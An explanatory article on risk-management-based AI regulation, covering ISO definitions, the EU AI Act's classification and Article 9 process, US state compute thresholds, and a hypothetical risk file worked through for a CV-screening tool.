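# How regulators use risk management to assess AI safety and compliance

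## What it means to regulate AI through risk management

Risk management means working out in advance what could go wrong with an activity, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and reducing the rest. Food processors and chemical plants practised it long before there were laws about artificial intelligence (AI), and most AI safety laws have now adopted it. These laws require companies that build or use AI systems to run a risk management process, keep records of it, and show those records to a regulator or auditor, but they don't describe what a safe system is.

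Much of this activity is still voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks are written policies for assessing and controlling severe risks from a company's most capable models. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legally required.

### Hazard, harm and risk

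Amazon built an experimental program that read job applications and ranked the applicants for recruiters, then abandoned it because it favoured men (Coglianese and Crum, 2025, *Leashes, not guardrails*). The program had learned from hiring records in which men far outnumbered women.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the preference that the program picked up from those records. The harm is that a qualified woman never gets an interview. Likelihood is the chance of that happening, and severity is how bad it is when it does. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

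The word "combination" doesn't specify a formula, and neither definition requires multiplying probability by severity. ISO/IEC do divide the probability into three parts: how many people face the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2,000 qualified women a year apply through the ranking tool, and it places 5% of them, or 100, too low for a recruiter to see. The recruiter also rereads a sample of the rejected applications and finds a quarter of the 100, which leaves 75 women a year wrongly turned away. If the vendor then retrains the program on balanced records and the error rate falls to 1%, the tool ranks 20 women too low and 15 are wrongly turned away. Those 15 cases are the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

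A tool with 15 such cases a year can be safe in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context under society's current values. Every product keeps some risk, and ISO/IEC are wary enough of the word "safe" to recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

It is harder to decide whether the lost interview in this example counts as harm. ISO/IEC limit harm to injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, which excludes a lost interview. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) includes mental, social and economic damage, and even the failure to deliver a benefit. The vendor therefore has 75 cases to deal with under the OPSS definition and none under the ISO/IEC one.

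### The cycle

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), which practitioners cite as ISO 31000, sets out the common procedure. Its guidelines apply to any organisation and any kind of risk. In mid-2026 ISO had a third edition in draft, but the 2018 text was still current. Before starting the risk management cycle, an organisation sets the scope of the exercise and its risk criteria, which cover how it will measure likelihood and consequences and how much risk it is prepared to take.

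1. **Identify.** The vendor looks for whatever could go wrong, including causes outside its control. An employer might, for instance, use the tool for jobs that the vendor never had in mind.
2. **Analyse.** It estimates likelihood and consequences, and checks how well existing controls work and how far to trust the estimates. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which is a particular nuisance when the consequences are severe.
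3. **Evaluate.** It compares the result with the criteria it set at the start. It may then do nothing more, keep its present controls, analyse further, treat the risk, or reconsider what it was trying to achieve.
4. **Treat.** It picks a measure, applies it, checks whether the measure worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it treats the risk again. A treatment can create risks of its own.
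5. **Monitor.** It keeps watching, because the applicants, the jobs and the program all change, and feeds what it finds back into the earlier steps.

Consultation and record-keeping run alongside all five. For a regulator the records matter most, since they are the part an outsider can inspect.

ISO wrote this cycle for organisations running their own affairs, so a legislator cannot simply copy it into a statute. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own and the effect can be good or bad. The organisation also sets its own criteria, although ISO wants it to consider its legal obligations and the views of the people affected. Legitimate treatments include buying insurance, which would pay the vendor's legal bills but not help the rejected applicant, and knowingly keeping the risk.

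Product safety practice is stricter. ISO/IEC put designing out the hazard first, adding guards second, and informing users last, and information can never substitute for the other two measures. The AI Act's definition of risk is also stricter, because it ties risk to harm and leaves out the company's objectives.

### Three designs of regulation

A legislator who wants fewer wrongly rejected applicants does not have to require risk management. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and matches a type of rule to each stage.

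A technology-based rule specifies the methods a vendor must use or avoid. For example, it might forbid the ranking tool from reading an applicant's sex. A performance-based rule sets a required result and lets the vendor choose how to reach it. It might cap the gap between the shares of qualified men and qualified women who reach a recruiter. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. It requires the vendor to identify hazards, choose controls, monitor them, train its staff and correct what fails, but it doesn't specify the controls or the result they must achieve.

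In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, the choice of regulatory design depends on how hard it is for the government to find a method that suits every firm and to measure results. Prescribing means works when firms are similar and their technology changes little, because one good method then suits them all. Prescribing results works when officials can measure those results easily. The case for a management rule is strongest when firms differ and results are hard to measure, because both other designs then work badly.

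Meat safety is a clear example of regulation through risk management. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that could not reliably detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to map its own process, find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point, and write down what it would do when a reading exceeded that limit. The department did not approve these plans in advance, but it reserved the right to read them and the plant's records and to take its own samples. It also set performance standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so it regulated both how plants managed risk and the results they achieved. Testing alone would not have been enough, because inspectors sample only a little of the meat and some of it ships before the laboratory reports back.

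### Why legislators chose process rules for AI

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI has the same two features in a more extreme form. Rules about means are easy to get wrong. If a rule bans racial variables, a model can still infer race from postal codes, and the ban may stop the developer from checking whether it does. Rules about results work for narrow products. Regulators can test a car brake that uses AI in the same way as any other brake. But a general-purpose model has no single output to test, because people use it for coding, research and many other tasks. Developers also know their own systems far better than officials do, and the systems keep changing.

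They prefer the image of a leash to that of a guardrail, since a leash allows movement but needs somebody to hold the other end. They advocate this design, but their description of existing law holds up. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes a different model of AI governance, also places almost all Western AI regulation so far, mandatory or voluntary, in the management-based category. The AI Act is the largest example, though it is not purely management-based. It requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems, which are those with uses, such as hiring, that fall under its strictest product rules. It also bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for the statistical properties of training data.

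The other reason to regulate through risk management is that AI capabilities grow faster than evidence about their risks. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma," in which a government that acts early may entrench a useless rule, while one that waits may leave people exposed. A rule that requires risk management eases this dilemma somewhat, because the duty to have a plan can stay the same while the plans change.

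California made this reasoning explicit. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice on governing generative AI, and their working group recommended a principle it called "trust but verify". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the state should draw on the industry's expertise and also build ways to check its safety claims independently. Companies would publish information about their models, outside evaluators and whistleblowers would have legal protection, and a reporting system would collect reports of harms that appear after release. The group endorsed no particular bill, but the state's 2025 law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), follows the idea closely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that under SB 53 companies design their own risk management and disclose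 the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain power to verify their claims. The law is also supposed to produce evidence for later laws.

### The firm defines the problem

Regulation through risk management relies on the company that knows most about a risk to report it, but that company often has the most to lose from describing it fully. A vendor of hiring software, for example, decides which hazards to look for. If it tests for bias against women but never for bias against older applicants, its file may be tidy and accurate but contain nothing about age, and an official who reads only the file will see competent work.

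Coglianese and Lazer model a firm's incentive as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*, and then whether to carry out the plan, which brings it a payoff *M* that may be negative. It expects a penalty *P1* if it never plans and *P2* if it plans but doesn't carry out the plan. So it plans when the payoff it expects, minus *C*, is better than losing *P1*, and it carries out the plan when *M* is better than losing *P2*. If good safety work were always profitable, both penalties could be zero and a law would be unnecessary. They think that in the most common case, neither planning nor carrying out the plan is profitable, so the government has to enforce both.

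Enforcing only the second half can backfire. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover an improvement worth $1 million to it, so planning is worth $100,000 in expectation. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover something that helps only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected value drops to minus $100,000. The firm would then choose not to plan, and if it has already planned, it has a reason to hide what it found. An AI developer deciding whether to run a test that might delay a profitable release faces the same calculation.

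Regulators can challenge a firm's conclusions, but they need to see how the firm reached them and have staff who can judge them. The US General Accounting Office found in 2002 that meat inspectors were in every plant but typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the safety plans. More detailed rules make checking easier, but they take away some of the flexibility that justified a management rule. Massachusetts asked chemical users for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic substances, which gives an inspector little to enforce. The federal Environmental Protection Agency instead listed the phases of operation, from initial startup to emergency shutdown, that a plant's written procedures must cover.

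### Two things called "risk-based"

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, finds that neither scholars nor officials agree on a definition of "risk-based". OPSS uses the term for the regulator's own conduct, particularly how it sets priorities, while *Regulatory Markets* uses it as another name for management-based regulation, which concerns what firms do.

The AI Act both classifies systems by risk and requires risk management. Higher risk brings stricter rules, according to *Risk levels* by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). Spam filters face few or no requirements. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) lists four levels, from minimal risk to outright prohibition, and hiring software is in the second highest. Risk management comes after this classification, when the provider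 of a particular hiring tool has to find and reduce that tool's dangers.

The law sorts AI systems into risk categories in advance, according to their use, so an excellent ranking tool and a dreadful one both count as high-risk. If the law puts a dangerous system in a low category, the provider may not have to produce a risk file for the regulator, whereas a provider that manages risk badly still has a file in which someone could notice the problem.

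The main regimes differ in legal force. Ziosi reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. At the federal level, the United States has only a voluntary arrangement for early government access to top models, which an executive order called for in June 2026. Lawfare noted in October 2026 that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

| Regime | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
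|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | In force since 1 August 2024. Duties start in stages; those for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Published in July 2025. Providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | Signed in September 2025, in effect since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding once in effect | Signed in December 2025, with duties due to start in January 2027 |
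| Illinois, frontier AI law | State law | Similar to California's, as Ziosi reported in November 2026 |
| US federal framework | Voluntary | Executive order of June 2026 |

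## Which AI systems must be assessed

The law requires a company to run a risk management process only if its AI system falls into certain categories. Legislators need simple criteria for these categories because companies apply them before anyone has studied the system's risks. The EU classifies most AI systems by their use, but it classifies general-purpose models, which have no single use, mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. California, New York and Illinois also use training computation as a criterion, and they impose their most extensive requirements only on companies with large revenues.

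### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act covers systems that companies sell or put into service in the EU, as well as systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. It exempts systems that serve only defence or national security and systems built solely for scientific research, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists four risk categories for the rest: unacceptable, high, transparency and minimal. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk. Transparency duties require chatbots, for example, to tell users that they are machines. Only high-risk systems need the full risk management process.

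Social scoring systems are illegal however well their risks are managed, but two newer bans depend partly on a provider's safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They apply to any system built for that purpose, and to an ordinary image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider of an image generator therefore has to study misuse and test its safeguards to find out whether its product is legal.

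The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

### The exemption that providers apply themselves

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Article 6* contains an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. The system's intended task must fit at least one of four descriptions. In hiring, these might look as follows:

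- **A narrow procedural task**, such as converting CVs into a single file format.
- **Improving work that a person has finished**, such as tidying the prose of a recruiter's written assessment.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions**, such as flagging a recruiter who has become unusually harsh, as long as the system doesn't replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
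- **Preparing for an assessment**, such as translating foreign diplomas.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as how well someone is likely to perform at work, so the ranking program would not qualify for this reason alone.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, without needing anyone's approval. It must write down its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database, and give the reasoning to a national authority on request. A provider that wrongly treats its system as exempt, whether by mistake or on purpose, does not produce a risk file.

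The register is the main safeguard, and the Omnibus reduced the information in it. Providers still have to register exempted systems, but the entry no longer includes a short summary of their grounds for claiming the exemption. An official who wants those grounds has to request them, which requires the country to have a working authority. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for 8 of the 27 member states, seven months after the deadline for appointing them.

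Providers also lacked official advice. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines with worked examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still out for comment in May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's summary, describes the draft as fairly strict. For example, a provider could not split a ranking tool into several small models and claim the exemption for each, because the draft treats the combination as one system.

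### AI inside regulated products

Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The AI is high-risk if it is the product or a safety component of it, and if the product's safety law requires an outside body to check the product before sale.

The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, a program that predicts which floor the next passenger will call from would normally be exempt, but one that detects a hand between closing doors would be high-risk.

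The European Union removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping laws. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Why the high-risk rules start late

As of December 2026, no provider has to follow the high-risk rules yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, which the EU's Official Journal published on 24 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original 2026 deadline.

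The regulation's preamble gives practical reasons for the changes. The Commission's guidance and the technical standards setting out how providers can comply were late, and many member states had not set up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act relies on. Legislators concluded that applying the rules on time would cost companies far more than expected. The preamble also states that the changes don't reduce the level of protection.

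That seems to conflict with the transitional rule. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the same applies to further copies of the same model. A vendor that releases its ranking tool in November 2027 and does not change the design could keep selling it to private employers without ever writing a risk file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

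The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A list of uses is little help in classifying general-purpose models, so the Act singles out those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must evaluate them and manage that risk. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

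The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The same duty applies to a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

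The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using separate criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if it has new reasons. The regulator therefore makes the final decision, whereas the provider of a hiring tool can exempt itself, though others can challenge the exemption later.

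### Thresholds in US state law

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model above that threshold. Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Additional duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the two thresholds are meant to cover the largest developers and most dangerous models while sparing smaller companies.

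New York and Illinois use the same figures as California. New York's original test included a $100 million minimum for computing costs and also covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* recounts how amendments in March 2026 replaced that test with California's wording. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

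These laws deal with catastrophes, and none is aimed at the program that ranks job applicants. Maldonado points out that other state laws cover discrimination, based on how people use a system.

### A worked example

Developers can estimate training computation with a common rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. For models that use only some of their parameters for any one token, the formula includes only those active parameters.

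Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11), all of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but 36% of California's, so the developer must notify the Commission, but the model doesn't make it a frontier developer under SB 53. Training would pass 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through. The two weeks for notification start when the developer knows the model will cross the EU threshold, which may be before training starts, since it can do this calculation in advance. A successor with twice the parameters and twice the tokens would take 1.44 × 10^26 operations and cross both thresholds.

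### What the criteria miss

The EU classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, but customers can change how they use the system after release. If an employer turns a general office assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, for example, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original company must then share documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. If it has, the employer must assess software that it didn't build and may be unable to inspect. Secure Privacy reads the draft guidelines as partly addressing this problem, because a disclaimer in the terms of service would not protect a company whose marketing encourages the excluded use.

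Training computation is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Maldonado argues that the thresholds have "no strong technical basis". The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, when no model on the market had reached it. Better training methods now produce the same ability with less computation, and distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability to one that cost far less to train. So two models with identical capabilities may face different rules. The threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Grok 3 became the first to cross it in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

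A further problem is how to count computation used after the initial training run. SB 53 counts some of it, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If the developer in the worked example used another 6.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, its model would exceed California's threshold. But the law doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer questions, and newer reasoning models get much of their ability from longer reasoning before they reply.

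The revenue test measures whether a company can afford the paperwork and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales could train a model as powerful as any on the market and face only California's lighter duties. The state legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may need to legislate again.

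Some of the most capable models may never go on sale. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that this exempts powerful models they use only internally, because the Act may cover models they never release publicly. SB 53 is clearer, since it applies from the start of training. It requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

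### The case for a crude threshold

A computation threshold is easy to apply. A developer needs only a few numbers, which it knows before it spends money on training, and an official can check the arithmetic. Maldonado would prefer that Congress order a federal definition based on dangerous capabilities. That would follow the risk more closely, but someone would have to test a model's capabilities to learn whether the law applies to it, and such testing is much of what the law is supposed to require. A computation threshold is cruder, but it avoids this circularity because regulators can use it to choose which models should undergo the expensive tests.

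Governments can also change which systems are covered. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. It has begun collecting evidence. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists six reports from the Commission's research arm, including one on the computation threshold and one on using a model's reach as a criterion.

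Revising the threshold works well when it is out of date, but not when computation no longer tracks capability. If a small distilled model can do what a giant one did a year earlier, a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover hundreds of harmless models. The EU can designate such a model individually, but SB 53 doesn't allow California to do so. The provider must also notify the Commission if a model below the threshold matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. But the provider has to judge whether the model does, and if it wrongly fails to notify the Commission, the Commission must find the model itself before it can designate it.

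## The risk management process for high-risk systems in the EU

Hiring software is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so from December 2027 its providers must run the risk management process in Article 9. The article is about a page long, and the Digital Omnibus did not change its wording. It sets out what the process must include, but each provider must work out how to measure risks and how much risk to accept.

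Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool from the earlier examples designed it to screen CVs for office jobs and sells it to 40 employers. Together, these employers receive applications from 2,000 qualified women a year.

### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to establish, carry out, document and maintain the process. A provider does not comply if it leaves its safety work undocumented or doesn't follow its written plan.

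Paragraph 2 makes the process continuous for as long as the system exists. It has four steps:

- **(a)** Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
- **(b)** Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- **(c)** Evaluate other risks that appear in data from monitoring after sale.
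- **(d)** Adopt measures against the risks from step (a).

A lost interview falls outside the ISO/IEC definition of harm, but the EU process also covers risks to fundamental rights. A tool that wrongly keeps women from interviews threatens their right to equal treatment, so the vendor has to address that risk. Foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that could result from ordinary human behaviour or a connection to another system. For example, an employer that bought the tool for office jobs might well use it for apprenticeship applications too.

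Step (d) refers back only to step (a), which concerns intended use, so a provider could argue that it must study misuse but need not act on it. Paragraph 5 undercuts that argument because it requires providers to reduce, by design, the risks they identified and evaluated under paragraph 2. Under *Recital 65*, a passage in the Act's preamble, providers need not give a system extra training just to address foreseeable misuse, although legislators encouraged them to consider it. The vendor therefore need not train its tool on teenagers' CVs, but it may have to stop employers from using the tool on those CVs.

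Paragraph 3 limits the risk management process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, has no duty to prevent a manager from ignoring the tool's shortlist and hiring a relative. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as transparency and human oversight, affect one another. For example, a persuasive explanation beside each candidate's ranking makes the tool more transparent but may also lead recruiters to trust the ranking and stop checking it.

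Paragraph 5 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable", without naming a level or a judge. To get there, the provider must:

- eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible;
- where appropriate, mitigate and control the risks that it cannot eliminate;
- give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

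*Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineers' association VDE, treats Article 9 as setting no order of priority among these measures. That seems too strong, because mitigation applies only to risks that the provider "cannot" eliminate, which puts design first. The article is less explicit about information coming last. The provider must also consider what the deployer is likely to know. For example, a small firm that hires twice a year may need an on-screen warning, while a recruitment agency could learn the same thing in training.

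Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system before release, and the tests can include trials in real-world conditions. The provider tests the system to choose the right risk management measures and to confirm that it performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider must set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so that it can't choose a pass mark to suit the results.

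Suppose the vendor decides that the tool may rank at most 2% of qualified women too low, and wants 95% confidence in the result. It tests the tool on 2,000 CVs from qualified women and finds 20 ranked too low. The best estimate of the error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true error rates compatible with the result) of about 0.6% to 1.5%. The tool passes because the whole interval is below 2%. With only 200 CVs and 2 errors, the estimate would still be 1%, but the interval would reach about 3.6% and the tool would fail.

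Some of these tests need sensitive data. The vendor has to know which applicants were ill to find out whether the tool treats people unfairly after an illness, and data protection law restricts the use of health records. The European Union addressed this in the Omnibus with a new Article 4a, which replaces a narrower provision. A provider may use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Employers can now run such checks under the same conditions, but Article 4a does not oblige them to.

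Article 9(9) requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 9(10) lets a company that already manages risk under another EU law, such as a maker of medical devices, combine the two processes. For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission may limit the application of Article 9 in those cases.

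### The draft standard

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard of about 70 pages numbered prEN 18228, sets out the detailed procedure. CEN and CENELEC, which are European standards bodies, wrote it at the European Commission's request. They circulated it for comment in May 2026, warning that it may change and should not yet be called a European standard. A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along, since the EU's Official Journal has cited it, according to Ingenieros.es's *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026). The Commission also plans guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements, separate from its draft guidelines on classification.

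The draft borrows heavily from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It copies the definition of the risk management file word for word: the "set of records and other documents that are produced by risk management". The steps also follow much the same order: risk analysis, evaluation, control, assessment of overall residual risk, a final review and monitoring after sale. Medical devices are a sensible model because, as with AI systems, the customer is often not the person at risk. A hospital buys an infusion pump that patients depend on, and an employer buys a CV-screening tool whose mistakes affect applicants.

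Unlike ISO 31000, the general standard behind the five-step cycle, the draft does not cover risks to the organisation itself.

The main addition to the medical model is fundamental rights. VDE points out that a provider must now assess discrimination and intrusions into privacy as well as physical injury, and must set criteria for when such risks are acceptable. Setting these criteria is difficult because some rights, such as freedom from torture, have no exceptions, while others, such as privacy, can be limited to protect other interests. The German edition of DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) has an annex on who must respect a right, how its scope and strength vary, and how to assess the extent of an interference. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but adds no requirements.

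### The CV-screening tool, step by step

The vendor first writes a risk management plan and its acceptance criteria. The draft requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the scales and limits below are the hypothetical vendor's own.

| Score | Likelihood: share of the exposed group harmed in a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01% | Inconvenience, such as retyping a form |
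| 2 | 0.01% to 0.1% | A delayed application |
| 3 | 0.1% to 1% | A lost interview |
| 4 | 1% to 10% | A lost route into an occupation |
| 5 | Over 10% | Danger to life or health |

The vendor multiplies the two scores and accepts a hazard if the result is 9 or below. It also allows at most 25 people a year to wrongly miss out because of the tool as a whole.

For risk analysis, the draft distinguishes a hazard from the risk scenario that exposes somebody to it, the hazardous situation that results, and the harm. For example, a program that ranks CVs may have learned to treat a career gap as a sign of unreliability, which is a hazard. In the risk scenario, an accountant returns to work after a year of cancer treatment and applies to an employer that reads only the top 50 CVs. The hazardous situation is that the program ranks the accountant's CV 180th, and the harm is that the accountant isn't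 invited to an interview. Writing out all four steps helps because the vendor can prevent the harm at several of them, by changing either the program or the way recruiters use the list.

The vendor finds three hazards:

- **A preference for men**, learned from old hiring records. The tool ranks 100 of the 2,000 qualified women too low, or 5%.
- **A penalty for career gaps.** Of 400 qualified applicants who spent over a year ill or caring for a relative, it ranks 60 too low, or 15%.
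- **Use for apprenticeships**, against the instructions. The 40 employers receive apprenticeship applications from 5,000 people under 18. The vendor guesses that 100 of these will go through the tool, which mistakes a short CV for a weak one and ranks 30 too low. That is 0.6% of the 5,000.

**Evaluation.** All three risks score above the limit of 9: 12 for the preference for men, 15 for career gaps and 12 for apprenticeships. The severity for apprenticeships is 4 because a teenager may lose the chance to enter a trade.

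**Control.** The draft follows the usual order of safe design, then protective measures, then information and training. To reduce the system's preference for men, the vendor applies the two controls from the earlier example. Retraining cuts the number of women ranked too low from 100 to 20, and having recruiters reread rejected CVs cuts it to 15. The vendor states the remaining error rate in the instructions.

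The vendor needs two attempts to fix the problem with career gaps. It first stops the tool from using the length of a gap in its rankings, which cuts the number of people ranked too low from 60 to 12. Rereading lowers that number to 9, or 2.25% of the group, but the risk score is still 12. The vendor then has the tool send anyone with a long gap to a recruiter without a ranking, which leaves only the 2 people whose gaps it fails to detect. This creates a new hazard, because a recruiter who receives these CVs in a separate pile will know what they have in common, so the vendor mixes them in with the ranked ones.

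For apprenticeships, the tool refuses to rank applicants if the job advertisement mentions one. The vendor estimates that this stops nine-tenths of the misuse.

| Hazard | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for men | 100 of 2,000 (5%): 4 × 3 = 12 | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%): 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Career gaps | 60 of 400 (15%): 5 × 3 = 15 | 2 of 400 (0.5%): 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Apprenticeships | 30 of 5,000 (0.6%): 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 of 5,000 (0.06%): 2 × 4 = 8 |

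**Overall residual risk.** The risk from each hazard is now acceptable, but the vendor must also judge the hazards together. At most 20 people a year still wrongly miss out, which is within the limit of 25. A woman returning from years of caring for a parent faces two of the hazards at once, so the vendor should test that combination separately. VDE notes that the vendor could not put the tool on the market if the overall risk were unacceptable.

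**Review and monitoring.** Before release, the vendor checks that it carried out the plan and records the result. After release, it collects information from employers and repeats any step that the new information calls into question.

**The file.** By this point the risk management file contains:

- the plan, the scales and the acceptance limits, with the name of whoever approved them;
- the chain from hazard to harm for each of the three hazards, with the estimates and where they came from;
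- the test plan, the thresholds with the date on which the vendor set them, and the results;
- every control, including the first fix for career gaps that fell short, and evidence that the final ones work;
- the residual scores, the overall judgement, the review, and later findings from monitoring.

An official who reads this file can check the arithmetic and challenge the assumptions, most obviously the guess that only 100 teenagers will go through the tool.

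### Where the method strains

The product of the scores is easy to misread because each step on the vendor's likelihood scale is a tenfold change but adds only one point. The score for the preference for men fell by a quarter, from 12 to 9, while the number of women harmed fell by 85%.

The same arithmetic can give trivial and grave harms the same score. Suppose 20,000 people a year apply through the tool. A formatting fault makes 2,400 of them retype their details, which scores 5 × 1 = 5. A data leak reveals one applicant's new address to a violent former partner, which scores 1 × 5 = 5. Both scores are well below the limit, and they give the vendor no reason to fix the leak first.

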